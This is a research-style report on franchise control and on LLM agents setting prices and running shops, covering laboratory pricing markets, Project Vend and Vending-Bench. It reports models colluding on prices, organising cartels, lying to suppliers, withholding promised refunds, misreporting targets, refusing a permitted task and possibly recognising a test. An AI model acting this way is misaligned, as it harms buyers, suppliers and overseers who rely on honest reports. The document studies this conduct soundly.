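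Atz and colleagues found no sign that franchisees received lower fees or a more successful brand in return for less freedom. When a chain tightened its control, its initial fee tended to rise. Royalties stayed close to the customary 6% of sales, chains with tighter control did not grow faster, and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission did not clearly fall. The researchers also surveyed franchisees, and 61% of the 309 whose chains they could identify said that control had become more onerous. That figure deserves little weight, because at most about 1% of the people contacted replied.

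The results count against the view that competition for franchisees forces chains to compensate them for any freedom they take away. But the study does not show that tighter control made franchisees worse off. The researchers could not see the profits of individual outlets, which would be the best measure of compensation, and they coded few terms that favour franchisees. They also do not claim that the contract terms caused the changes in fees.

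### Control and liability

Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, a court can hold one party responsible for another's wrongdoing because of their relationship. In franchise cases, the outcome often depends on how much the franchisor controlled the outlet's daily operations, so greater control may make the franchisor liable for more of what goes wrong there.

In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), a worker at a franchised restaurant in California said that her manager had sexually harassed her, and she sued both the restaurant's owner and Domino's. The state's Supreme Court ruled for Domino's by four votes to three. It held that a franchisor is liable in such a case only if it has a general right to control matters such as hiring, supervision, discipline and dismissal. The owner handled those matters, and Domino's detailed standards for running the restaurant were not enough to make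 it liable.

The dissenting judges thought a jury should decide who was really in control. The owner had testified that a Domino's representative told him to get rid of the manager, and that he feared losing his franchise if he ignored such instructions. Atz and colleagues object more broadly that franchisors now get much of the control that comes with owning the outlets without investing the capital or taking on an employer's obligations.

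The majority had a sensible reason for its rule. A franchisor has to insist on common standards, and franchising would hardly be workable if every standard made it liable for everything its outlets did. But the rule fits a printed manual better than software. A manual may require enough staff for the lunch rush, while a scheduling program can set the exact hours a particular employee works on Friday. If the franchisee has to accept that schedule, the franchisor is close to directing the employee itself.

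Wisconsin's Supreme Court used a narrower test in *Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen* (2004), asking whether the franchisor controlled the specific part of the business that caused the harm. Under that test, a compulsory ordering program would have no bearing on a harassment claim, but it could matter a great deal if it also set how long staff kept chicken on sale and a customer fell ill.

Compulsory software can make outlets more consistent and give a plaintiff better evidence of the franchisor's control. Yum's app for restaurant managers answers questions such as how hot to set an oven, and Salter and colleagues expect it to improve compliance with the brand's standards. A plaintiff could use a log of those answers to show exactly what the franchisor told the restaurant to do.

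A franchisor can try to reduce its legal risk by calling the ordering tool optional while rewarding owners who follow its recommendations. This could work quite well if courts look only at the contract. In 2009, the Japan Fair Trade Commission looked beyond the contract, relying on what Seven-Eleven's field staff had told owners. With software, courts could similarly examine how often owners override it and what happens to them afterwards.

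### Terms for the next contract

Franchise bodies have started to publish advice on contracts for AI tools. *AI in Franchising* (Graff, 2026), an article on the Canadian Franchise Association's website, recommends that a franchisor's contract with its software supplier cover audit rights, data ownership, limits on using the data to train models, and who is responsible if the tool fails. Graff also wants people to oversee tools that affect prices, hiring or discipline. She thinks a chain that cannot explain how a tool works should not use it for decisions that materially affect people.

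She also recommends that a person be able to take over when a tool fails. Taco Bell's automated drive-throughs became a well-known example of such a failure in 2025, after a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water. That mistake was easy to spot, but five extra lunch boxes are much less obvious, and an owner might accept them every day for a year.

The main weakness of this advice is that the franchisee is not a party to the supplier's contract. If a faulty forecast leads a store to order 20 boxes instead of 13, the owner pays for the waste while the franchisor collects a higher royalty. A right to compensation from the supplier would then belong to the franchisor, which gained from the error.

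Owners need corresponding terms in the franchise agreement. They should be able to see the program's target for empty shelves, keep a copy of every recommendation and have a person review any penalty for ignoring one. The franchisor should also pay for part of the waste when an owner accepts an order unchanged, but not all of it, because the owner would then have little reason to check the order or to mark down the last few boxes in the evening.

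## Language models setting prices in laboratory markets

Companies built each of the pricing and ordering programs described so far for one job, but a large language model can do the same job when given a page of instructions. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted pricing tools that use generative AI. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) notes that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a template for merchant agents that can prepare price changes for a person to approve.

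Calvano's Q-learning programs had to learn each market from scratch. A language model does most of its learning beforehand, from a huge body of text that includes textbook accounts of competition and price wars. It can price sensibly after a few dozen rounds as a result, but its training also builds in assumptions about how sellers behave that its owner didn't choose. Because few companies make the most capable models, competing shops may well use the same one.

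Pricing tools built on language models are too new to have public price records like those for the German petrol stations, so the evidence comes from simulated markets.

### Two sellers run by GPT-4

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment in the winter of 2023–24 and have added to it since, with the latest version dating from August 2026. They used the market in which Calvano and colleagues had tested Q-learning. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make, and in each round each sells

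100 × *e*^(8 − 4 × own price) / (*e*^(8 − 4 × own price) + *e*^(8 − 4 × rival's price) + 1)

units. The 100 is the number of potential buyers, and the final 1 represents their option of buying nothing. The competitive price is 1.47, at which each seller earns 22.3 a round. The joint-monopoly price is 1.92, at which each earns 33.75. Cheating is tempting here too, because a seller that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 while its rival stays put earns about 41 that round and leaves the rival with 20.

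A language model sets each seller's price. Every round it receives a prompt with four parts:

1. a short instruction to maximise long-run profit
2. the cost of a unit, and a price above which nobody will buy
3. a record of the last 100 rounds, with both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit
4. the notes it wrote in the previous round, in one file for plans and one for insights.

Each agent replies with its observations, new versions of both files and a price. The prompt does not include the demand formula or any indication that the rival is a program, and the two agents cannot send each other messages. Fish and colleagues multiplied all sums of money by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, in case the models reacted to the size of the numbers.

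The first test was whether each model could price well without a rival. GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three runs, and after 100 rounds it was almost always earning at least 99% of the possible profit. Claude Instant settled on a wrong price every time. GPT-3.5 settled on a price only once, and it was also wrong. Llama 2 could not keep to the reply format. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, in one case because its advice might "manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers".

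GPT-4 depended heavily on its notes. In a further test, it found the best price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased both note files after every round.

### The effect of one sentence

Fish and colleagues wrote two versions of the instruction for the two-seller experiment. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. In the *profit prompt*, the researchers added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the *undercutting prompt*, they allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They did not refer to collusion, retaliation or price wars in either version.

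The researchers ran 21 markets of 300 rounds with each prompt and averaged the results from the last 50 rounds. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69, or 15% above the competitive price, and the profit-gain index was about 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to those of a joint monopoly.

When the researchers asked whether a lower price would sell more, agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20. The undercutting prompt therefore changed which considerations the model acted on, rather than supplying missing information about demand.

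Fish and colleagues also tried to lower prices by rewriting the undercutting prompt to say that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. An impatient seller should find price cuts more attractive, but the average price fell only from 1.69 to 1.685. The agents mentioned price wars in their plans more often than before. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model give it more weight.

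When one seller used the profit prompt and the other used the undercutting prompt, both still charged more than the competitive price. The seller with the undercutting prompt charged less than its rival and earned more. But a firm would not necessarily gain by switching from the profit prompt to the undercutting prompt. Two sellers with the profit prompt earned nearly as much as a monopoly would, and a firm that switched might lose more from its rival's lower prices than it gained in sales.

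The effect of prompt wording has replicated more consistently than the price level. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. The profit prompt again produced clearly higher prices, with 76% of runs above the competitive level. With the undercutting prompt, only 29% of runs were above that level, and the average price was below it. Whether an ordinary-looking instruction leads to high prices therefore depends on the model used.

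Explicit warnings lower the prices agents charge, sometimes to below the competitive level. In seven runs, Garra told agents with the profit prompt that someone was monitoring the market, and their average price fell from 1.73 to 1.58. A hidden penalty that reduced the profits agents saw when prices stayed high brought it down further, to 1.51. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) instructed pairs of GPT-5-mini agents not to collude, and most of the pairs ended up charging about 1.04. At that price each seller earns about 2 a round, a tenth of what it would earn under ordinary competition. No firm would keep that instruction for long, and a regulator would find it hard to check whether a firm had kept it.

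*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports the opposite problem, that reasoning models have a bias towards collusion that largely overrides the instructions in a firm's prompt. The two findings are hard to reconcile without testing the same instructions on the same models. For now, a firm can't assume that a prompt that worked with one model will work with its replacement.

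Asking the model about collusion is no safer. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the answer was no, and a careful seller might well have accepted that without checking further.

### Reasoning about price wars

Researchers can test whether the aim of avoiding a price war keeps prices high by adding that idea to a language model's text and rerunning its pricing decisions, which they can't do with a human manager. Fish and colleagues first split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60% of those 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

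They then reset each of the 42 markets to an early round and replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, such as advice against drastic price drops. They also erased the agent's insights file, in case the old notes contradicted the new plan. Over 3,024 tests, the agent's next price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run, or about 9% of the difference between the competitive and joint-monopoly prices.

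Erasing the insights file might have affected prices by itself, but the content of the inserted sentence must also have mattered. When the researchers erased the file in the same way and inserted plans to undercut the rival instead, prices fell by 0.038. The price-war sentence had a smaller effect on agents with the profit prompt, probably because they were already pricing as if they had read it.

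The evidence that the agents punished price cuts is weaker. After a seller cut its price by 0.10, its rival's next price was about 0.01 lower with the profit prompt and 0.002 lower with the undercutting prompt. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, but reactions this small would do little to deter price cuts. If a seller permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66, its rival would eventually lower its own price by only about 0.05. The first seller would still earn about 39 a round, well above the 33.75 it would have earned by staying at 1.92.

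A sudden, deep price cut, like the ones Calvano and colleagues forced on their programs, might provoke a stronger reaction than the small, ordinary changes behind these averages. In Garra's experiment, agents given the undercutting prompt reacted more strongly to their rivals than agents given the profit prompt did, so stronger retaliation cannot be the general explanation for the profit prompt's higher prices. The language models seem to have kept prices high mainly because their plans treated a price war as likely and harmful, whether or not the rival would have started one.

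The agents behaved similarly as buyers. Fish and colleagues had two of them bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, with the higher bidder winning and paying its bid. Competition should push the bids up to the item's full value. When told that lower bids mean higher profits, each bidder kept 11.5% of the value on average, which cost the auctioneer about 23%. When told instead that higher bids win more often, each kept only 0.6%.

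### When the sellers differ

In most of these experiments the two sellers used the same model with the same instructions, which makes coordination about as easy as it can be. Keppo and colleagues asked how much of the price increase remains when the sellers differ.

Their theory uses the same threat as the two-seller market at the start: after any cut, the price returns permanently from 7 to 5.33. For simplicity, their model lets a cheating seller cut its price only to 5.33. The seller then earns 27.8 in that round and 22.2 in every later round, instead of 25 in each. The immediate gain and each later loss are both 2.8, so a seller that values next round's profit at 50% or more of this round's gains nothing overall by cheating. Both sellers must be that patient, because a less patient seller will undercut however patient the other is.

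Missing data increase the patience sellers need to keep prices high. If a seller's rival notices a price cut only with probability *ρ*, the required patience in this market becomes 1/(1 + *ρ*). It rises from 50% when the rival notices every cut to 67% when it notices half of them and 91% when it notices a tenth.

To test these predictions, Keppo and colleagues used the same market as Fish and colleagues, with agents running on a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They prompted patient agents to value next round's profit at 95% of this round's, and short-sighted agents to consider only the current round. They ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run.

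| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but one cannot see the other's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% |
| Language model and trained Q-learning program | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
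| Larger and smaller versions of the model | 1.78 | 21% |

Prices never settled in the pairs that included a Q-learning program, so the figures for those pairs are for the lower of the two prices in the last round. The language model tried to keep its price steady, while the Q-learning program kept jumping between prices.

Differences in patience and data clearly weakened coordination, as the theory predicted, but did not end it. A short-sighted seller should have brought the price down to 1.47. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller settled at about 1.65 and the short-sighted one at about 1.60. Each could have earned more that round by charging around 1.55, but the gain was only about 5% of profit for the patient seller and 1% for the short-sighted one, too little to put much pressure on prices.

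The results for GPT-5-mini raise more doubt about the claim that such coordination is fragile. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, 57% above the competitive price. The price fell to 2.00 when one agent was short-sighted and to 2.09 when one lacked data. Keppo and colleagues see the same pattern as before, but 2.31 is far above the joint-monopoly price of 1.92. Two sellers charging 2.31 would each earn only about 24 a round, barely more than under competition, while at 2.00 they would each earn about 33. The difference in patience therefore made the sellers better off by bringing the price closer to the joint-monopoly level, and buyers still paid 36% more than the competitive price.

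### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient DeepSeek agents from two to five. They compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, and the third column shows its values, calculated with the same demand formula.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Price increase | Joint-monopoly price |
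|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 |

Keppo and colleagues put the increase for five sellers at only 3% and conclude that coordination failed. Coordination did become much harder with more sellers. Two sellers took 195 rounds on average to settle, four took 542, and five never settled within 1,000. But buyers facing five sellers still paid at least 15% more than they would have under competition.

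Three sellers ended up charging almost exactly the joint-monopoly price. This may be partly coincidence, since sellers who cannot communicate might also converge on 2.00 because it is a round number.

Bichler and colleagues found that prices did not fall steadily as the number of sellers increased, although they ran each market only once. Three agents using Google's Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly undercut each other and then raised prices again. By round 74, four such agents had reached the highest price buyers would pay, and they stayed there.

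### What the agents can see

Bichler and colleagues used a much harsher market for their main tests. The products are identical, and the cheapest seller gets all 1,000 sales, or tied sellers split them. Each unit costs the seller 0.10, and buyers will pay up to 0.36. With two sellers, competition should bring the price down to between 0.10 and 0.126. Most conventional learning programs eventually reached that range, although some needed several million rounds.

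Two Gemini agents kept prices high even here when given the same kind of prompt and records as Fish and colleagues' agents. Buyers received only 15% of the gains from trade.

In another set-up, the seller's software consulted Gemini only once every 25 or 50 rounds, which is much cheaper. The model received a summary of its own sales and profit at each price, but no rival prices. It returned a probability for each price, and the software used these probabilities to draw a price at random each round. Two such sellers soon undercut each other down to the competitive level, and buyers received 95% of the gains.

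To find out which change was responsible, the researchers varied one feature of Fish and colleagues' market at a time, with five runs each. They scored prices from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the joint-monopoly price). The original set-up scored close to 1, and it still did when the model returned probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the score, as did replacing the round-by-round record with a summary. Making both changes lowered it further, and the complete low-price set-up scored 0.13. Results varied a lot between runs, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact scores.

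The agents' notes changed in the same way. When agents had full records and could see rival prices, they discussed how the rival might respond in at least 96% of their notes. When they had summaries and could not see rival prices, they did so in no more than 6%, and wrote mostly about which prices had sold well. An agent that cannot follow its rival's prices has little evidence of how the rival might retaliate.

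Keppo and colleagues' result on missing data supports the RealPage settlement less directly than they suggest. Both laboratories hid prices that any customer could see, whereas the settlement restricts confidential lease data, not public rents. A rule based on the laboratory results would have to limit what software may read from a rival's website or from Germany's petrol price feed.

Even that might not work when sellers use different set-ups. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw everything with one that saw only summaries. When both could see rival prices, they charged close to the maximum of 0.36 after about 45 rounds. When the second agent could not see its rival's prices, it worked out from its own sales that it could sell at high prices, and it raised its price after the first agent did. The price then moved in cycles and averaged about 0.26, still more than twice the competitive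 level. The agent with less information earned 71% of the profit towards the end, because it usually charged a little less than its rival. Each of these results comes from a single run.

### Language models against other software

Many sellers will face rivals that use older software. Bichler and colleagues matched the low-price language-model set-up against four conventional learning programs, ten times each, over 2,000 rounds. It took 71–72% of the profit on average by undercutting the other programs, which were still experimenting with high prices. Buyers received 72–84% of the gains from trade. A firm may therefore adopt a language model because it competes well, and high prices may become a problem only once its rivals adopt one too.

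An agent can more easily lead a rival to higher prices when the rival follows a simple rule. One rival in the experiment raised its price by a step after every round in which it made a sale and lowered it after every round in which it did not. A Gemini agent with full records matched this rival's price from the third round on. Both then made sales every round, so the price kept rising and reached the maximum in round 21. The FTC alleges that Amazon's Project Nessie exploited rivals' price matching in a similar way, but people had designed that strategy.

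A better-informed opponent can stop a language model from keeping its price high. One program used the language model's price to calculate what every possible price of its own would have earned, and it priced one or two steps below the language model. It earned 71% of the two sellers' combined profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds the language model stopped charging a high price, and both sellers' prices fell to about 0.19.

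### The same model behind both sellers

If two shops rent the same model and give it similar instructions, the model may fill gaps in those instructions the same way for both. The shops could then arrive at the same high price without sharing an adviser or exchanging data. Sellers may also use the same instructions, since people already share ready-made pricing assistants on OpenAI's GPT Store, as Fish and colleagues point out.

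It is unclear how much sharing a model contributes to coordination. The strongest evidence that using different models reduces it comes from Keppo and colleagues, who paired a language model with Q-learning, but those are different kinds of program. When they paired a larger language model with a smaller one, the two coordinated nearly as well as identical models, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following. However, both had learned their reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, so they were closely related. A better test would pair models from different developers and compare them with identical pairs in the same market.

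Unless firms have to disclose which model they use, regulators will not be able to tell whether neighbouring sellers use the same one. Researchers likewise could not tell which German petrol stations used the same program.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Most of these experiments don't allow new sellers to enter the market, although high prices would normally attract them. Garra added a third seller that picked its prices at random from around 1.47. The two language models then charged about 1.33 with the profit prompt and 1.29 with the undercutting prompt, both below the new competitive price of 1.38. The result probably overstates how much protection entry gives, because this seller paid nothing to enter and never learned to go along with high prices.

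Costs also stay fixed in these experiments. In a real market, a rival may cut its price because its supplier has become cheaper, and an agent that mistakes this for an attack could start a price war. A visible rise in costs could instead give every seller an opportunity to raise prices at once. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high with small random changes in demand and with products of unequal quality, but neither test involved changes in costs.

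In the experiments, each seller has one product and unlimited stock. A supermarket has thousands of products and sells some cheaply to attract customers, and a caterer with food about to spoil has a strong reason to cut prices. Bichler and colleagues add that real customers differ and have to search for offers, and that real sellers do not all change prices at the same time. Most of these complications probably make coordination harder, but the experiments cannot show by how much.

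No person approves the prices in these experiments. A manager might reject a price that would embarrass the shop, or notice that customers had stopped coming. But managers vary in how much they compete on price. Fish and colleagues describe research by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with weaker cognitive skills set lower prices and got into more price wars. Replacing such a manager with a language model that avoids price wars could raise prices even if no rival used a language model.

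The agents in the laboratory cannot write to each other, which makes it more competitive than some real markets. Fish and colleagues note that language models running simulated vending businesses, in an experiment by the testing company Andon Labs, did use channels other than price to collude.

Learning time is less of an obstacle than it was for Q-learning. The 195 rounds that two patient DeepSeek agents needed would take about six months in a shop that changes prices daily and eight days in one that changes them hourly.

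The models are a moving target. Several studies used the same two-seller market, so their prices are directly comparable.

| Model | Instruction | Average price | Relative to the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023 version) | Undercutting prompt | 1.69 | +15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Undercutting prompt | 1.40 | −5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Profit prompt | 1.73 | +17% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32 billion parameters | Be patient | 1.80 | +22% |
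| GPT-5-mini | Be patient | 2.31 | +57% |
| GPT-5.2 | Profit prompt | 1.79 | +22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Profit prompt | About 1.9 | About +30% |

The GPT-5.2 result comes from 21 runs that Fish and colleagues did in February 2026, two months after OpenAI released the model. The average price was about 70% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, but profit was only 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Some sellers must therefore have priced above the monopoly price or charged very different prices from one another.

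Bichler and colleagues also tried the newer GPT-5.6 Terra in their winner-takes-all market. Without its reasoning mode, two sellers charged the maximum in almost every round and split the profit equally. With reasoning, the price stayed nearly as high, but one seller took 96% of the profit. These were single runs too, and none of the studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The results so far provide no evidence that more capable models price more competitively without being asked to.

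## Language models running shops

The sellers in the laboratory markets only chose prices. A shopkeeper also has to find suppliers, haggle, decide what to stock and sometimes turn a customer down. Since 2025, language models have done all of this in simulations and a few real shops. In some simulations, they could also write to their rivals.

### A fridge in the office

In spring 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, was told to make a profit by selling popular products bought from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

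Claudius chose the stock and set the checkout prices without asking anyone. It could search the web and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging service. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

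The shop lost money, most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. An employee had jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others then asked for cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up the cost. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

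Customers also persuaded Claudius to give them discount codes and free goods, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. At 25% off, a shop loses money on any item marked up by less than a third. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

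It also made things up. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It described a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee called Sarah, and claimed to have signed a contract at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what caused this. The invented account was a more serious commercial error than the blazer claim, because customers could have lost money, although the blazer got more attention.

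### Checklists and an AI chief executive

The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, reports that the business expanded to New York and London and that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The business still could not reliably profit from even its most popular items.

Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item. It also had a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. It could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to approve every purchase. Under the definitions used in this report, it was a market agent when setting prices but only a recommendation tool when buying.

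Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedure. Claudius had to check cost and delivery time with its research tools before quoting for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. A separate agent for custom clothing and gifts also did well, probably because it left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink.

The supervising agent, a chief executive named Seymour Cash, was much less useful. It set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash granted requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the full price of a sale, while a discount gave up only part of it. In one message Cash understated the gap to its own revenue target by $63.55. Some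 nights the two agents wrote to each other for hours about "eternal transcendence". Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses, which is evidence against having one copy of a model supervise another.

The sales figures cannot show which change had the largest effect, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions in overlapping stages, and its staff were growing tired of pressing Claudius for deals at the same time.

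The agents remained easy to mislead. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound before a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic also handed the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. They manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

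### Shops outside the office

The shop was an unusual market because Anthropic's employees enjoyed testing Claudius and could get the same drinks free from the staff fridge. The other early machines had similar customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven of them, all in the offices of AI companies and related firms.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in the Cow Hollow district of San Francisco. Its manager is Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models. *World's first AI store manager* reports that Luna received $100,000 and used it to lease the premises, negotiate with suppliers and hire staff. According to Slashdot, the shop was losing money fast by September, and an SFGate reporter found no customers there. In *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, Schäfer also reports losses but says the employees are content.

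The losses are hard to interpret. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. If so, the publicity may be worth more to the company than the sales.

Luna issued warnings to a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Headlines in August overstated Luna's role by saying it had fired the worker. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had also forgotten the lateness policy it had written. The human review mattered because an employer who applies a forgotten rule months late can easily treat two workers differently.

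Another Andon Labs agent, Mona, has made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, according to Distill Intelligence, but it's hard to judge its profit without knowing its costs. Online businesses have done no better. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent businesses and run them with real money. Fifteen of these businesses had made 12 sales in total, and all had lost money, from $18 for Exhibit Volume to $503 for a service that prints funeral programmes. New businesses often lose money at first, whoever runs them, but these are far from making the million dollars in the test's name, which is also the goal that Hadfield and Koh quote.

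### A simulated year

A simulation can put many models through the same year, while a real shop slowly produces a single result. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests whether a model can keep a simple business going over a long period, and early models sometimes failed. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not stock its machine, searched for a support team that did not exist and declared the business closed. When it was still charged daily fees, it sent an emergency email complaining that they were unauthorised.

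The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers online, agrees on prices by email and pays. The goods arrive at a storeroom, and the agent moves them to the machine and sets their prices. Sales depend on the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent cannot pay this fee on more than ten consecutive days. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds at any time. The score is the bank balance after a year, averaged over several runs.

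The record score was $5,478 before February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515 by September. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* gives $63,000 as the result of a good year, so Astra earned about a quarter of that.

An agent that runs one vending machine well may not run a network of them well. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five language-model agents on a network of machines with a shared warehouse, where every restocking visit cost money. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple rule for ordering and moving stock.

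In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. Each agent is scored separately, but they can email and trade with each other, so one agent can propose a higher price to the others.

### Cartels, false quotes and unpaid refunds

Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in February 2026, with an average of $8,018. Inc. quoted Andon Labs as saying that the model was "highly motivated to win" and took worrying actions more often than earlier models. In the arena, it organised a price-fixing cartel with all three of its rivals, according to Claude World. The price of bottled water rose to $3, and the agent wrote that its "pricing coordination worked", Futurism reported. If human owners did this, it would be explicit collusion. Opus 4.6 also steered rivals to expensive suppliers, denied it months later, and sold chocolate bars at a steep markup to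 competitors that badly needed stock.

It also treated suppliers and customers badly. It told one supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it was also buying elsewhere, and got a 40% price cut. It promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to send it. Its review of the year listed refund avoidance as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. Those savings account for only a small part of its $2,540 lead over the previous record holder, Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

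Behavior varied among later Claude models. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and showed none of the other habits. In June, its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that deception had returned. Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

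A game from July shows why such cartels are fragile. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for bottles of water that cost each seller $1.50. Once Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. If buyers all go to the cheapest machine, the undercutter earns 64 cents a bottle instead of 65, but sells three times as many bottles. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the cut, Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement, although Sol had broken it first. Management replied to every report that it might or might not act, and it never did.

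*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Opus 5 later broke 11 agreements. This helps buyers, because a cartel does not raise prices for long if its members break their agreements. But the agents were not refusing to collude on principle, and the same proposals would have done more harm if rivals had kept the agreements.

In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) tested three newer models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. None colluded, but all three lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed it had made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier it paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price.

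| Model | Average final balance | Towards rivals | Towards suppliers and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Organised a cartel | Lied to suppliers, withheld a promised refund |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games | Invented supplier bids, ignored complaints |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No misconduct cited | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Did not collude | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
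| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to rivals, did not collude | Lied to suppliers, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

Andon Labs cites earlier GPT models as examples of agents that scored well without misconduct. This description fits GPT-6 Astra but is too favorable to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proposed the $2.15 minimum price two months earlier.

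### Did the models know it was a game?

Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was in a simulation, according to Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). No real customer lost $3.50, and bluffing in a board game does not make someone a fraudster, so the misconduct might not occur in a real shop.

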